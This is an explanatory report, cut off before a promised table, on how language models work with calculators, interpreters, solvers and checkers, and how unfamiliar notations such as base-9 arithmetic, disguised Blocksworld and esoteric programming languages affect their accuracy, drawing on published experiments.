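# Deterministic tools and checkers for language models on unfamiliar formats

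## What does a deterministic tool add to a language model?

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, write software and solve problems in mathematics or planning. Many systems now combine the model with a second program, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter, that does part of the work by fixed rules. This is appealing because calculators do not make arithmetic mistakes. But the model still has to read the problem before the calculator can help, and problems sometimes arrive in a notation, wording or layout that the model has rarely encountered.

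A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every candidate token. The system then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services give varying answers even at "temperature 0", the setting that always takes the most probable token.

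A perfectly repeatable model could still be wrong. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that training for next-token prediction favours text that is plausible from one step to the next, rather than a derivation that holds as a whole. In one of their examples, a model correctly works out that two sisters planted 10 flowers between them, halves that to get 5 each, and then gives its final answer as 6.

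A deterministic tool is a program outside the model that always returns the same output for the same input. Anthropic uses "deterministic" in the same way when it contrasts ordinary software with AI agents. A deterministic tool can still be wrong, as when a currency converter uses last year's exchange rates. The tools discussed here also follow rules that people can inspect and test.

Some of these tools, which this report calls computing tools, produce the answer. A Python interpreter runs a program and returns the result. A logic solver takes facts and rules in a formal notation and works out what follows from them. For example, the statement that a blue book stands to the right of a yellow one on a shelf of five becomes two variables, blue and yellow, each with a value from 1 to 5, and the constraint that blue is greater than yellow.

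A checker leaves the work to the model, then accepts or rejects the result. A plan validator steps through a plan from the starting situation and accepts it if each action is possible when it is taken and the goal is met at the end. An answer checker compares a final answer with a reference answer, which is how most benchmarks score answers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by its rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), an overview of systems that combine neural networks with formal reasoning, cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a neural network proposes the steps and Lean verifies the finished proof.

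The present form of the idea dates from November 2022, when two groups published very similar methods. *PAL* (for "program-aided language models"; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a short Python program for each problem and left the solving to the interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share of right answers from 65.6% with written step-by-step reasoning to 72.0%. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) raised the average from 56.7% to 68.9% over seven sets of mathematical and financial questions. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to logic. A model translates the problem into formulas, a solver draws the inference, and a last module turns the result back into an answer. *Externalising Reasoning by Teaching Language Models to Use Programs as Tools* (Gemmell Górriz, 2026), a thesis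 begun when this approach was still a hypothesis, describes program execution as the industry's default.

In early papers, Gao and colleagues claimed accurate computation "given the correctly generated program", and Pan and colleagues claimed faithful reasoning as long as the problem is formulated correctly. An unusual notation makes these conditions harder to meet.

### Four steps and one sum

A system with a deterministic tool goes through four steps:

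1. **Translation.** The model turns the problem into a program, a formula or the content of a tool call.
2. **Tool call.** The model picks a tool and sends it the request in the form it requires.
3. **Computation or check.** The tool runs.
4. **Use of the result.** The model takes what came back and builds its answer on it.

Addition in base 9 shows how a language model and a deterministic tool work together. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. So 27 in base 9 means 2 × 9 + 7, which is 25 in decimal, and 62 in base 9 is 56 in decimal. Their sum is 81 in decimal, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. Similarly, 15 + 26 in base 9 is 14 + 24 = 38 in decimal, which is written as 42 in base 9.

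Suppose a user asks for 27 + 62 and 15 + 26, says the numerals are in base 9, and the model has a decimal calculator. For the first sum, a model that uses the calculator correctly converts the numerals to decimal, sends 25 + 56, receives 81 and converts it back to 100 in base 9. A model that misreads the numerals as decimal sends both sums unchanged and gets 89 and 41, which are wrong even though the calculator added correctly. An interpreter would do no better, since it runs any valid program it receives. Pan and colleagues make the same point about logic solvers, noting that a formula can be valid and still misstate the problem.

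Errors can also occur after a good translation. The model may answer from learned patterns instead of using the calculator, or send a malformed request. It may also omit the last conversion and report 81 where the user needed 100. Chiatti and colleagues likewise hold that reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, as well as on the tool's correctness. They call both the selection and the combination "often brittle".

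Only the third step, the calculation, does not depend on the wording of the problem, because the calculator receives 25 + 56 or 27 + 62 rather than the user's sentence. Odd notation therefore cannot make the calculation less accurate, but the calculator also cannot detect when the model has misread the problem.

The chance that all four steps go right is a product:

P = (translation) × (call) × (computation) × (use)

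Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. With invented numbers, the product for sums in ordinary notation might be 0.98 × 0.99 × 1 × 0.99, or about 0.96. If translation falls to 0.70 for base 9, and the call and the use of the result each fall to 0.95, the product is about 0.63. A better calculator would not help, because the computation factor is already 1. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, which for base 9 is the 0.70 for translation.

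P slightly understates the share of right answers, because a system can also be right by luck. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both base 9 and decimal, so a model that reads the base-9 sum as decimal still gets it right.

Pan and colleagues measured something close to two of these factors. On 231 questions from the American law school admission test, the solver could run 32.6% of the formulas GPT-4 wrote, and 60.0% of those led to the right answer, so both steps succeeded on just under 20% of the questions. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts wrote in natural language, the figures were 79.9% and 80.4%, or 64% together. The full system scored higher, 43% and 79%, because it fell back on the model's own reasoning whenever a formula failed to run. Newer models have long replaced GPT-4, so these percentages are out of date, but one of its errors is still instructive. In a ranking puzzle,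 GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve, so the solver reasoned correctly from a reversed premise.

A language model working without external tools has to read the problem correctly, with some chance r, and then carry out n steps of calculation, each with some chance q of being correct, so its overall chance of success is r × qⁿ. Chen and colleagues calculate that at 90% accuracy per addition, the chance of getting through 50 additions without an error is below 1%. A computing tool replaces qⁿ with the chance that the model calls the tool properly and uses the result properly, which need not shrink as the calculation grows. The gain is very large when n is 50 and close to nothing for a two-digit sum. The tool leaves r unchanged, because the model still has to read the problem correctly.

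Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers from the Program of Thoughts experiments, all to questions about financial tables and text. In 95% of them, the error was in the program the model wrote, not in how the interpreter ran it. The program had wrong values in 47% of the answers, wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%.

### What a checker can catch

A checker tests an output against a specification, a formal statement of the conditions the output must satisfy. Suppose the developer of the base-9 system adds a simple specification that every digit of the answer must be below 9. The checker rejects 89, since 9 is not a base-9 digit, and accepts 41.

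A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates its specification. The digit check is sound, and 41 meets its specification because both digits are below 9. But that specification requires only a well-formed numeral, and the user wanted the sum. A false acceptance occurs when a checker approves an output that is not what the user intended, and a sound checker can produce any number of them.

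There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit base-9 numerals. A system that always adds them as decimals gets 1,260 right, only because no column in those pairs adds up to nine or more. The digit check rejects another 1,068 answers because they contain a 9. The other 2,856 answers are wrong but pass the check.

These results also show why a system needs to be measured by coverage as well as accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems for which the system delivers an accepted answer. Here it is 4,116 out of 5,184, or 79%, and only 31% of the delivered answers are right, compared with 24% without a check. The model can try again after a rejection, but it may repeat the same misreading every time. Cai, Wang and colleagues point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) that drawing more samples can leave a shared, systematic error unchanged.

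A stricter specification, requiring the answer to equal the base-9 sum of the two numerals, would reject 41. But someone has to write that specification, and if the same model writes it after reading the numerals as decimal, the check will accept 41 and reject 42.

Rejecting 42 would be a false rejection, which means refusing an output that is correct given what the user intended. Often the cause is more trivial than a misread problem. For example, a digit check that scans every character would refuse "42 (base 9)" because of the 9 in the label. Real marking has similar faults. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures and judged that the model's answer was correct in about 5% of them.

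### Unfamiliar, hard, long or hostile

An unfamiliar format is a notation, naming, wording or layout that is rare in the model's training data, although the underlying task is unchanged or the user has fully explained it. It is one kind of distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a system was built or trained on and those it now receives. Addition in base 9 is an example, because the quantities and the column-by-column method are the same as in decimal and the user has named the base.

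The example comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who changed one background condition in standard tasks but kept the reasoning procedure the same. Their variants included addition in other bases, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check whether a model had understood the new condition, they also gave it a much simpler task under the same condition, such as naming the next integer in base 9. The rarity of a condition seems to matter more than its distance from the usual case. The models of 2023 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten.

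A harder problem, unlike one that is merely in an unfamiliar format, demands more reasoning or knowledge in any notation. The distinction is not always clear. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums have more digits on average and so might be slightly harder, and they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. As a rough test, the difficulty came from the format if it disappears when the problem is restated in ordinary notation.

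An unfamiliar format is different from a hostile input, which is text written to make the system misbehave, such as a line hidden in a document that tells the model to ignore the stated base. A user who asks for 15 + 26 in base 9 wants the right answer, and a filter for suspicious instructions would not flag the request.

The difficulty of an unfamiliar format should also be distinguished from that of a longer computation, which the first program-aided experiments tested. Gao and colleagues made a second version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. With written reasoning, the share of right answers fell from 65.6% to 23.1%. With the interpreter, it fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. When they compared the model's written reasoning on 25 questions in both versions, it was nearly identical in 16, so in most cases the model had understood the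 question and then failed at the arithmetic. A computing tool helps most with this kind of failure. In the base-9 sums, the arithmetic is easy, and getting the right answer depends almost entirely on whether the model acts on the words "in base 9".

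## How far do unfamiliar formats still mislead a model working alone?

In 2023, renaming the actions in a simple planning task cut GPT-4's score from about a third to 4%. In more recent tests, the strongest model lost only 6% of its successes when names were changed, while several smaller or older models lost more than half. How much a tool could help therefore depends on the model. It also depends on the format, because models that cope quite well with strange names still fail at rare programming languages.

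### Why a change of names matters

During training, a language model learns whatever patterns help it predict the next token. "15 + 26 =" is followed by 41 in many documents and by 42 in very few, so a model can get the decimal sum right by following the pattern. When a user adds "in base 9", the correct answer is 42, and following the pattern gives the wrong one. To answer correctly, the model has to give those three words more weight than everything it learned about 15 and 26 in training.

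Details irrelevant to the task can mislead a model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a model whether an item's price lay between two bounds, then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. Changes of this kind lowered accuracy, although a procedure that only compared the numbers would have given the same answers in either currency.

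Other cues, such as meaningful names, are useful. Anyone who reads "pick up the red block" knows without being told that the hand is now full and the block has left the table. To test what a model can do without this help, researchers remove the names but keep the rules.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is an old test problem in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. A hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can only take a block with nothing on top of it.

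Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested models on these problems and on a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. The disguise replaces the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The prompt states every rule in the new words, which means that the model has all the information it needs. Here is a small problem in both wordings:

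| | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A is on B. B is on the table. A is clear. The hand is empty. | A craves B. Planet B. Province A. Harmony. |
| Goal | B is on A. | B craves A. |
| Plan | Unstack A from B. Put down A. Pick up B. Stack B on A. | Feast A from B. Succumb A. Attack B. Overcome B from A. |

In the disguised version, "attack B" requires province B (B is clear), planet B (B is on the table) and harmony (the hand is empty). At the start, province B is missing. "Feast A from B" makes it true but ends harmony, and "succumb A" restores harmony, so "attack B" can be the third action. A patient reader can check the whole plan by ticking off facts like this, without knowing that the puzzle is about blocks.

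Changing the names in a problem makes no difference to conventional planning programs, but it sharply reduced GPT-4's success rate. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems and 4.3% when the names were disguised. With random strings for names and no example, it solved none.

A year later, results were much the same for models that answer without long reasoning. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that the best of these, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and that none reached 5% on the disguised ones. They also gave GPT-4 a dictionary in the prompt for turning the strange words back into ordinary Blocksworld, but its score rose only to 10%. Even when told what "attack" stood for, GPT-4 mostly failed to apply the dictionary throughout the problem and then plan with the result.

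The most extreme failure came from a model trained specifically to plan. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) further trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 solved problems from each of eight planning domains. It then produced valid plans for 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems of familiar length. On disguised problems it scored 0%, and none of its plans could run to the end. The model often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains instead of using the actions in the prompt.

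None of their remedies raised that figure above zero. They shuffled the order of the sentences in the training prompts, added written reasoning, trained the model to correct its own mistakes and applied reinforcement learning (training by reward). In two domains that were new to the model but described in sensible words, shuffling raised the share of plans that could run from 20% to 76%, although none of them reached the goal. The small model could apparently make some use of new rules in ordinary language, but not of familiar rules in misleading language. This is a very clear case of following cues, but narrow training on a small model makes such behavior more likely, and a large general model need not behave the same way.

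### New names and reasoning models

The first big improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the names were random strings and the problem description was more formal, it solved 37.3%. It also declared 11.5% of these solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names.

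Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made a harder and more current comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They have since extended it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, elevator scheduling and a box-pushing puzzle. They also made a second version of every task, with all the names replaced by random strings. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. Only plans that passed a plan validator counted as correct.

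| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The strongest conventional planner in the comparison, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that total when the names were random strings. For this model, the large gap seen in 2023 has nearly closed. With random names, GPT-5 still solved a quarter fewer tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 two fifths fewer.

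Recognising the disguised domains may have helped Gemini somewhat, but it can't be the main reason for its high score. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and it may have been trained on many similar problems. It never identified the other four. Its score fell by a net seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not.

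Smaller models' accuracy depends heavily on the choice of words. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave 300 four-block puzzles to several models. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 96% in ordinary wording and 35% in the standard disguise. GPT-4.1 went from 92% to 18%. The researchers then made up 14 more sets of replacement words, and QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. It did worst when the new words told a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they had little to do with each other. This fits the idea of misleading cues rather well, since the model has to unlearn the order of events it expects from gardening words.

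Some of that unlearning is visible inside the model. As QwQ reasons, its internal representation of "attack" moves towards its representations of the same action under other names, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted these later representations near the start of new attempts, accuracy rose to at most 43%. So the model works out new meanings from the context, which improves its answers.

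One of the 15 sets of names consisted of random strings. With that set, QwQ identified the task as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and used only about 2,000 tokens, whereas a successful solution with the other names typically took 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in QwQ's training data. A disguised test can become familiar once it is published, which is a reason to trust newly generated tests more than old ones.

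Replacing some of the familiar words in a problem lowers a model's accuracy, but by less than replacing all of them. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, October 2026) renamed a growing share of the vocabulary in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, by then an old model, solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half and 40.0% with all. With only 40 problems, the error margins for the highest and lowest scores overlap slightly. The model always returned a plan, but as more names changed, more of the plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

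Not everyone accepts disguised names as a fair test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps meaningful action names, arguing that disguising them would test symbol manipulation, not planning in natural language. This is sensible for testing whether an assistant can plan a delivery, since customers will describe the task in ordinary words. But people also give models names that mean little to an outsider. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) mentions proprietary configuration files and companies' internal languages, which are absent from public text. For those, a model has to learn what a name means from the documentation, much as it does with a disguised name like "attack".

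### Arithmetic in other bases

Wu and colleagues tested models on counterfactual tasks, such as addition in base 9, and got results similar to those from disguised Blocksworld. The 2023 models did consistently worse when a background condition changed, though they often kept some ability.

A reasoning model can write out the conversion that an unfamiliar base requires. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses the 2023 addition prompt, includes a model's answer to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converts the numerals to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the sum back to base 7 to get the correct answer, 146.

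In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of one to ten digits and 32 attempts per problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which is generous because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to believe. By this standard, every model solved every base-10 addition problem. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four kinds, with 40% of problems unsolved on average.

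The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It evidently can add in base 7, but very unreliably. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

DeepSeek-R1-7B, a slightly larger model, failed to solve 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications and 74% of four-digit ones. The model struggled with the length of the calculation. Written multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and sixteen for two four-digit numbers, along with more carrying and adding. A failure to understand base 7 can't explain the jump, because base 7 means the same thing in both cases.

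The base still made a difference, since fewer multiplication problems went unsolved in base 10. This is probably because models have seen the decimal times table very often and the base-7 table hardly ever. To work out 5 × 6 in base 7, a model has to convert the familiar 30 to 42, or else convert the whole problem to decimal and back, and each conversion can introduce an error. In the earlier formula r × qⁿ, an unfamiliar base can therefore lower the chance of a correct answer by adding steps (n) or making each step less reliable (q), even if the chance of reading the problem correctly (r) barely changes.

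All eight models are open, and the largest has 120 billion parameters. The experiments did not include the strongest commercial models, which may well do better.

### Rare programming languages

Models working alone have made the least progress on rare programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 programming problems, from adding two integers to classical algorithms, to be solved in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with the full documentation in the prompt and no chance to run the code, the highest score was seven of the 80 problems (8.8%). GPT-5.4 reached it in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in several directions across a grid, after seeing three solved examples. Under these conditions, no model solved a problem outside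 the easiest quarter.

It would be wrong to put the whole drop from 100% to 8.8% down to unfamiliarity. These languages are also hard by design. In Python, `print("A")` prints the letter A. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which do things like move one cell along a tape or add 1 to the current cell, and a program that prints A looks like this:

`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

The program builds the number 65, the code for A, by adding 8 to a cell eight times and then adding 1. A skilled programmer with the manual open would also find this slow and error-prone. Restating the problem in ordinary notation, such as Python, as a test removes the difficulty, but it also removes a lot of extra work that the original language creates.

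The types of error help to separate the two causes. GPT-5.4 had not mastered the format of Whitespace, Unlambda or Shakespeare, where between 70% and 100% of its programs broke the rules of the language and so failed before they started. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, for example, but the models often put in visible characters. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid, and the most common fault was wrong output. The model often had the right general algorithm but lost track of details, such as which cell of the tape it was on.

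Sharma and Chopra link this split to how rare the languages are. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck, 86 under Befunge-98 and 11 under Shakespeare. But rarity predicts the scores only roughly. Whitespace has 125 projects, many more than Shakespeare, yet no model solved any Whitespace problems, while several solved one or two problems in Shakespeare, so the particular demands of each language must matter too.

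Letting the model try again without feedback doesn't help much either. With eight attempts per problem instead of one, GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% to 8.8%, and every model still scored zero in Whitespace. The benchmark's best-known figure, 11.2%, comes from a setting where an interpreter ran the code and returned the errors, so it doesn't measure a model working alone.

### Misreading and long calculations

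A low score on an unfamiliar format can come from misreading the format or from failing at a long calculation, and the same model can have both problems. o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% on ordinary Blocksworld to 52.8% on a disguised version, even though the disguised problems did not need longer plans. When Valmeekam and colleagues kept the ordinary names but gave it larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, so length lowered its score more than the disguise did.

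This is even clearer for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names and on 129 with random ones. The names therefore account for only a small part of its failures. Many of the tasks are very large, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Size also explains why GPT-4.1 could solve 92% of the four-block puzzles in ordinary wording but only three of the 45 Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. The names matter more for DeepSeek-R1, which failed on 203 tasks with ordinary names and 267 with random ones. Each model had a single attempt, so differences of a few tasks mean little. Gemini 3 Pro even solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

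The two problems are hard to separate completely, because models cope with strange formats by reasoning for longer. QwQ-32B averaged about 3,600 tokens on ordinary puzzles and 16,200 on disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more when the names were random, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. It may therefore have understood the rules of some tasks that it failed only when the names were random, but run out of tokens. A higher limit might fix those failures, but it would not help with a Whitespace program that contains visible characters.

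## Does handing the computation to a tool keep the answer right?

In recent experiments, a computing tool removed most of the failures that come from long calculations. On a binary arithmetic puzzle, two leading models went from 3% correct to at least 98% once they could run code. But that puzzle came with a complete explanation of its notation. On questions that depend on everyday knowledge, using a solver made GPT-4o's answers much worse.

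### A sum with a missing term

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, built their puzzle from Boolean circuits, which compute with only two values, 0 and 1. Multiplication works as usual, so a product is 1 only if every factor is 1. Addition also works as usual, except that 1 + 1 = 0. So a sum is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1, and adding the same value twice changes nothing. Mathematicians call this system GF(2).

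Each puzzle has a hidden formula that is a sum of products. Each product, or term, multiplies one switch bit by three of 12 data bits. For example, the term s₅·v₂·v₇·v₁₁ is 1 only if switch 5 and data bits 2, 7 and 11 are all 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows, each showing one setting of the bits and the formula's output for that setting. It has to find the next term.

In every row, the switch of the missing term is on and all later switches are off. The switches of the known terms are on or off at random. If M stands for the product of a term's three data bits, the output y is

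y = (s₁·M₁ + s₂·M₂ + … + s_g·M_g) + M_{g+1}

The part in brackets is a mask. About half of the known terms are switched on in any row, and together they flip the output in some rows. A model that has these terms can compute the mask for each row and add it to the output. This cancels the mask, because adding a value twice changes nothing, and leaves only the missing product M_{g+1}.

There are 220 ways to choose three data bits from 12, so a guess succeeds about 0.45% of the time. The known terms do not narrow this down, because the puzzle generator picks the data bits of each term independently.

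The rows are no use without the known terms either. Each row has ten 1s and two 0s among its data bits, so the product of any three has a 6/11 chance of being 1. If m known terms are switched on in a row, then for someone who doesn't know what they are, the chance that the output equals the missing product differs from one half by only ½ × (1/11)ᵐ. That is 4.5 percentage points when one term is on, 0.4 points when two are on, and effectively nothing when 60 are on. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026), an explanatory essay on the research, compares the known terms to a key, without which the new evidence looks like noise.

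### One step by hand

A smaller version of the puzzle has four data bits and uses two in each term, so there are six possible answers. The known terms are s₁·v₁·v₂ and s₂·v₂·v₄. The solver receives the first four columns below, and the remaining columns show the working.

| Row | s₁ s₂ | v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ | Output | s₁·v₁·v₂ | s₂·v₂·v₄ | Mask | Output + mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
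| 2 | 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 in rows 1 and 2, so both missing data bits must be 1 in both rows. Row 1 has 1s in positions 1, 3 and 4, and row 2 has them in positions 1, 2 and 3. They share positions 1 and 3, so the missing product is v₁·v₃. Rows 3 and 4 are consistent with this, since each has a 0 in one of those positions.

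Anyone who forgot the mask would get a wrong answer without any warning, because v₃·v₄ fits all four raw outputs. Those outputs are 1 only in rows 1 and 4, where v₃ and v₄ are both 1.

With 127 known terms, the procedure is the same but much longer. About 64 terms are switched on in each of 32 rows, so there are roughly 2,000 products to work out, none harder than those in the table. The rows almost always provide enough information to identify the answer. Once the mask is removed, more than one of the 220 candidates fits all 32 rows in fewer than 0.4% of puzzles.

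### Results with and without code

At 127 known terms, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each got 3 of 100 puzzles right without tools. That is slightly better than guessing, which would do that well only about 1% of the time, but too low to be useful in practice. When the models could write and run code, Sol got 50 of 50 right and Opus got 49 of 50.

The models may still have been accurate at the individual steps. In the earlier formula r × qⁿ, n is now about 2,000. If every row had to come out right, an average of one mistake per 580 products would bring the success rate down to 3%. This figure is rough because a clever solver could use fewer rows. Still, a model could get more than 99.8% of the products right and fail nearly every puzzle.

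Koplow and colleagues found a similar pattern in two small open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They asked how many of the known terms an ideal solver would need to see to match each model's score. Without tools, this number generally grew more slowly than the number of known terms, by as little as 0.71 per additional term, so the models fell further behind as the puzzles got longer. With tools, it grew by 0.96 to 1.08 per additional term, so the error rate no longer depended much on puzzle length.

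The small models often needed several tries. With many known terms, one program was frequently not enough for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, but its accuracy rose as it got more chances to run its code, see the result and repair it. At 31 known terms, tools increased total tokens by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with tools than without, because running a program replaced pages of written calculation.

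### Switching execution off

Writing a program may help a model even if nobody runs it, because code forces the model to set out the procedure precisely. A system with tools also gives the model several turns to reconsider. Either effect might explain the improvement without the interpreter adding anything.

Koplow and colleagues tested this with an ablation that removed only code execution. The models first worked on puzzles with 31 known terms and could run code. They then had to find the next term, with 32 known, without running code. They kept the whole history of the previous step, including the program that had worked, and could revise their answers over further turns. Accuracy without execution was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing.

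This is strong evidence that the interpreter itself made the difference, because the models already had a correct method that needed only new data and still could not carry it out in text. The same failure could occur in systems where a model writes code and then predicts its output instead of running it.

The experiment provides much less evidence about misread formats. The prompt gives the number of variables, the known terms, the active switch and the positions to search. It puts spaces between the bits so that the tokenizer does not run them together. The marking program accepts an answer in the wrong notation if the positions are right. These choices suit a test of calculation because they remove most other causes of failure, but they also push the chance of reading the problem correctly close to 1. Galanti calls the benchmark "deliberately narrow" and acknowledges that it does not establish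 how often the same collapse occurs in messier natural-language tasks.

### When errors grow with the length of the chain

A different puzzle gives a similar result, though more errors remain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, asked 12 models to sort a row of items into a given order by swapping adjacent ones. For example, to turn 3 1 2 into 1 2 3, you swap the first two items and then the last two. The test puzzles had 8, 12 or 16 items and needed up to 60 swaps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42% alone and between 76% and 94% with an exact solver. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so they are somewhat older than those in the circuit experiment.

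The formula r × qⁿ assumes that every step is equally reliable. Guo and colleagues argue that steps get less reliable as the chain of reasoning grows, because the model's attention is spread over more and more of its own text. For GPT-4o they estimate the chance of an error at step d as 0.02 + 0.001 × d, so it is about 2% at the beginning and 5% by step 30. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

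P = exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

This gives 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30, very close to GPT-4o's actual scores. A constant error rate of 2% would have given 55% for 30 steps. The researchers chose the numbers to fit these results, so the close match is not independent confirmation, but a statistical test did favour a growing error rate over a constant one. Their explanation in terms of attention is less secure, because they estimate that the spreading of attention that they measured directly accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in errors.

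Other remedies helped far less than giving the models a solver. Encouraging the models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by about one percentage point, as did training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked solutions. Telling the models how many swaps the best solution needs raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points.

Guo and colleagues trace the remaining 6% to 24% of failures with an exact solver to the exchange between the model and the tool, such as formatting the request or copying out the result. Longer puzzles made this worse, and GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell from 94% on the shortest to 82% on the longest. A tool can keep the calculation accurate at any length, but a longer answer gives the model more chances to make a copying error. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) also reports that a small model working with a logic solver miscopied a correct solution table on 91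 puzzles in one run and 66 in another.

The swapping experiment also favors tools, because the solver finds the entire answer and the model hardly has to work out what to compute. In the circuit experiment, the models had to write the program themselves, which is closer to what a user with an unusual problem would need.

### Logic grids and everyday knowledge

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, December 2025) compares tasks in which solvers help with tasks in which they hurt. Its scores are out of date because its models are older, with GPT-4o from 2024 and CodeLlama-13B from 2023. The comparison between tasks is still useful because the paper tested GPT-4o on all of them.

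The solver helped most on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of houses and a list of features, such as the owner's name, lunch and favourite colour. Clues like "Peter is directly left of the person who loves the spaghetti eater" determine a single arrangement. The number of possible arrangements grows from 4 for two houses with two features to about 10¹⁷ for six houses with six.

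It did worst on EntailmentBank, where the model gets a list of plain statements about science and has to combine a few of them to answer a question. Its results on two variants of the GSM8K word problems fell between these extremes. GSM-Hard is the large-number version that Gao and colleagues made, and GSM-Reversed gives the final answer and asks for one of the starting values.

GPT-4o either reasoned in text or wrote a program in Python or Prolog (a language for stating facts and rules). In some tests, the prompt included one worked example of a translation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

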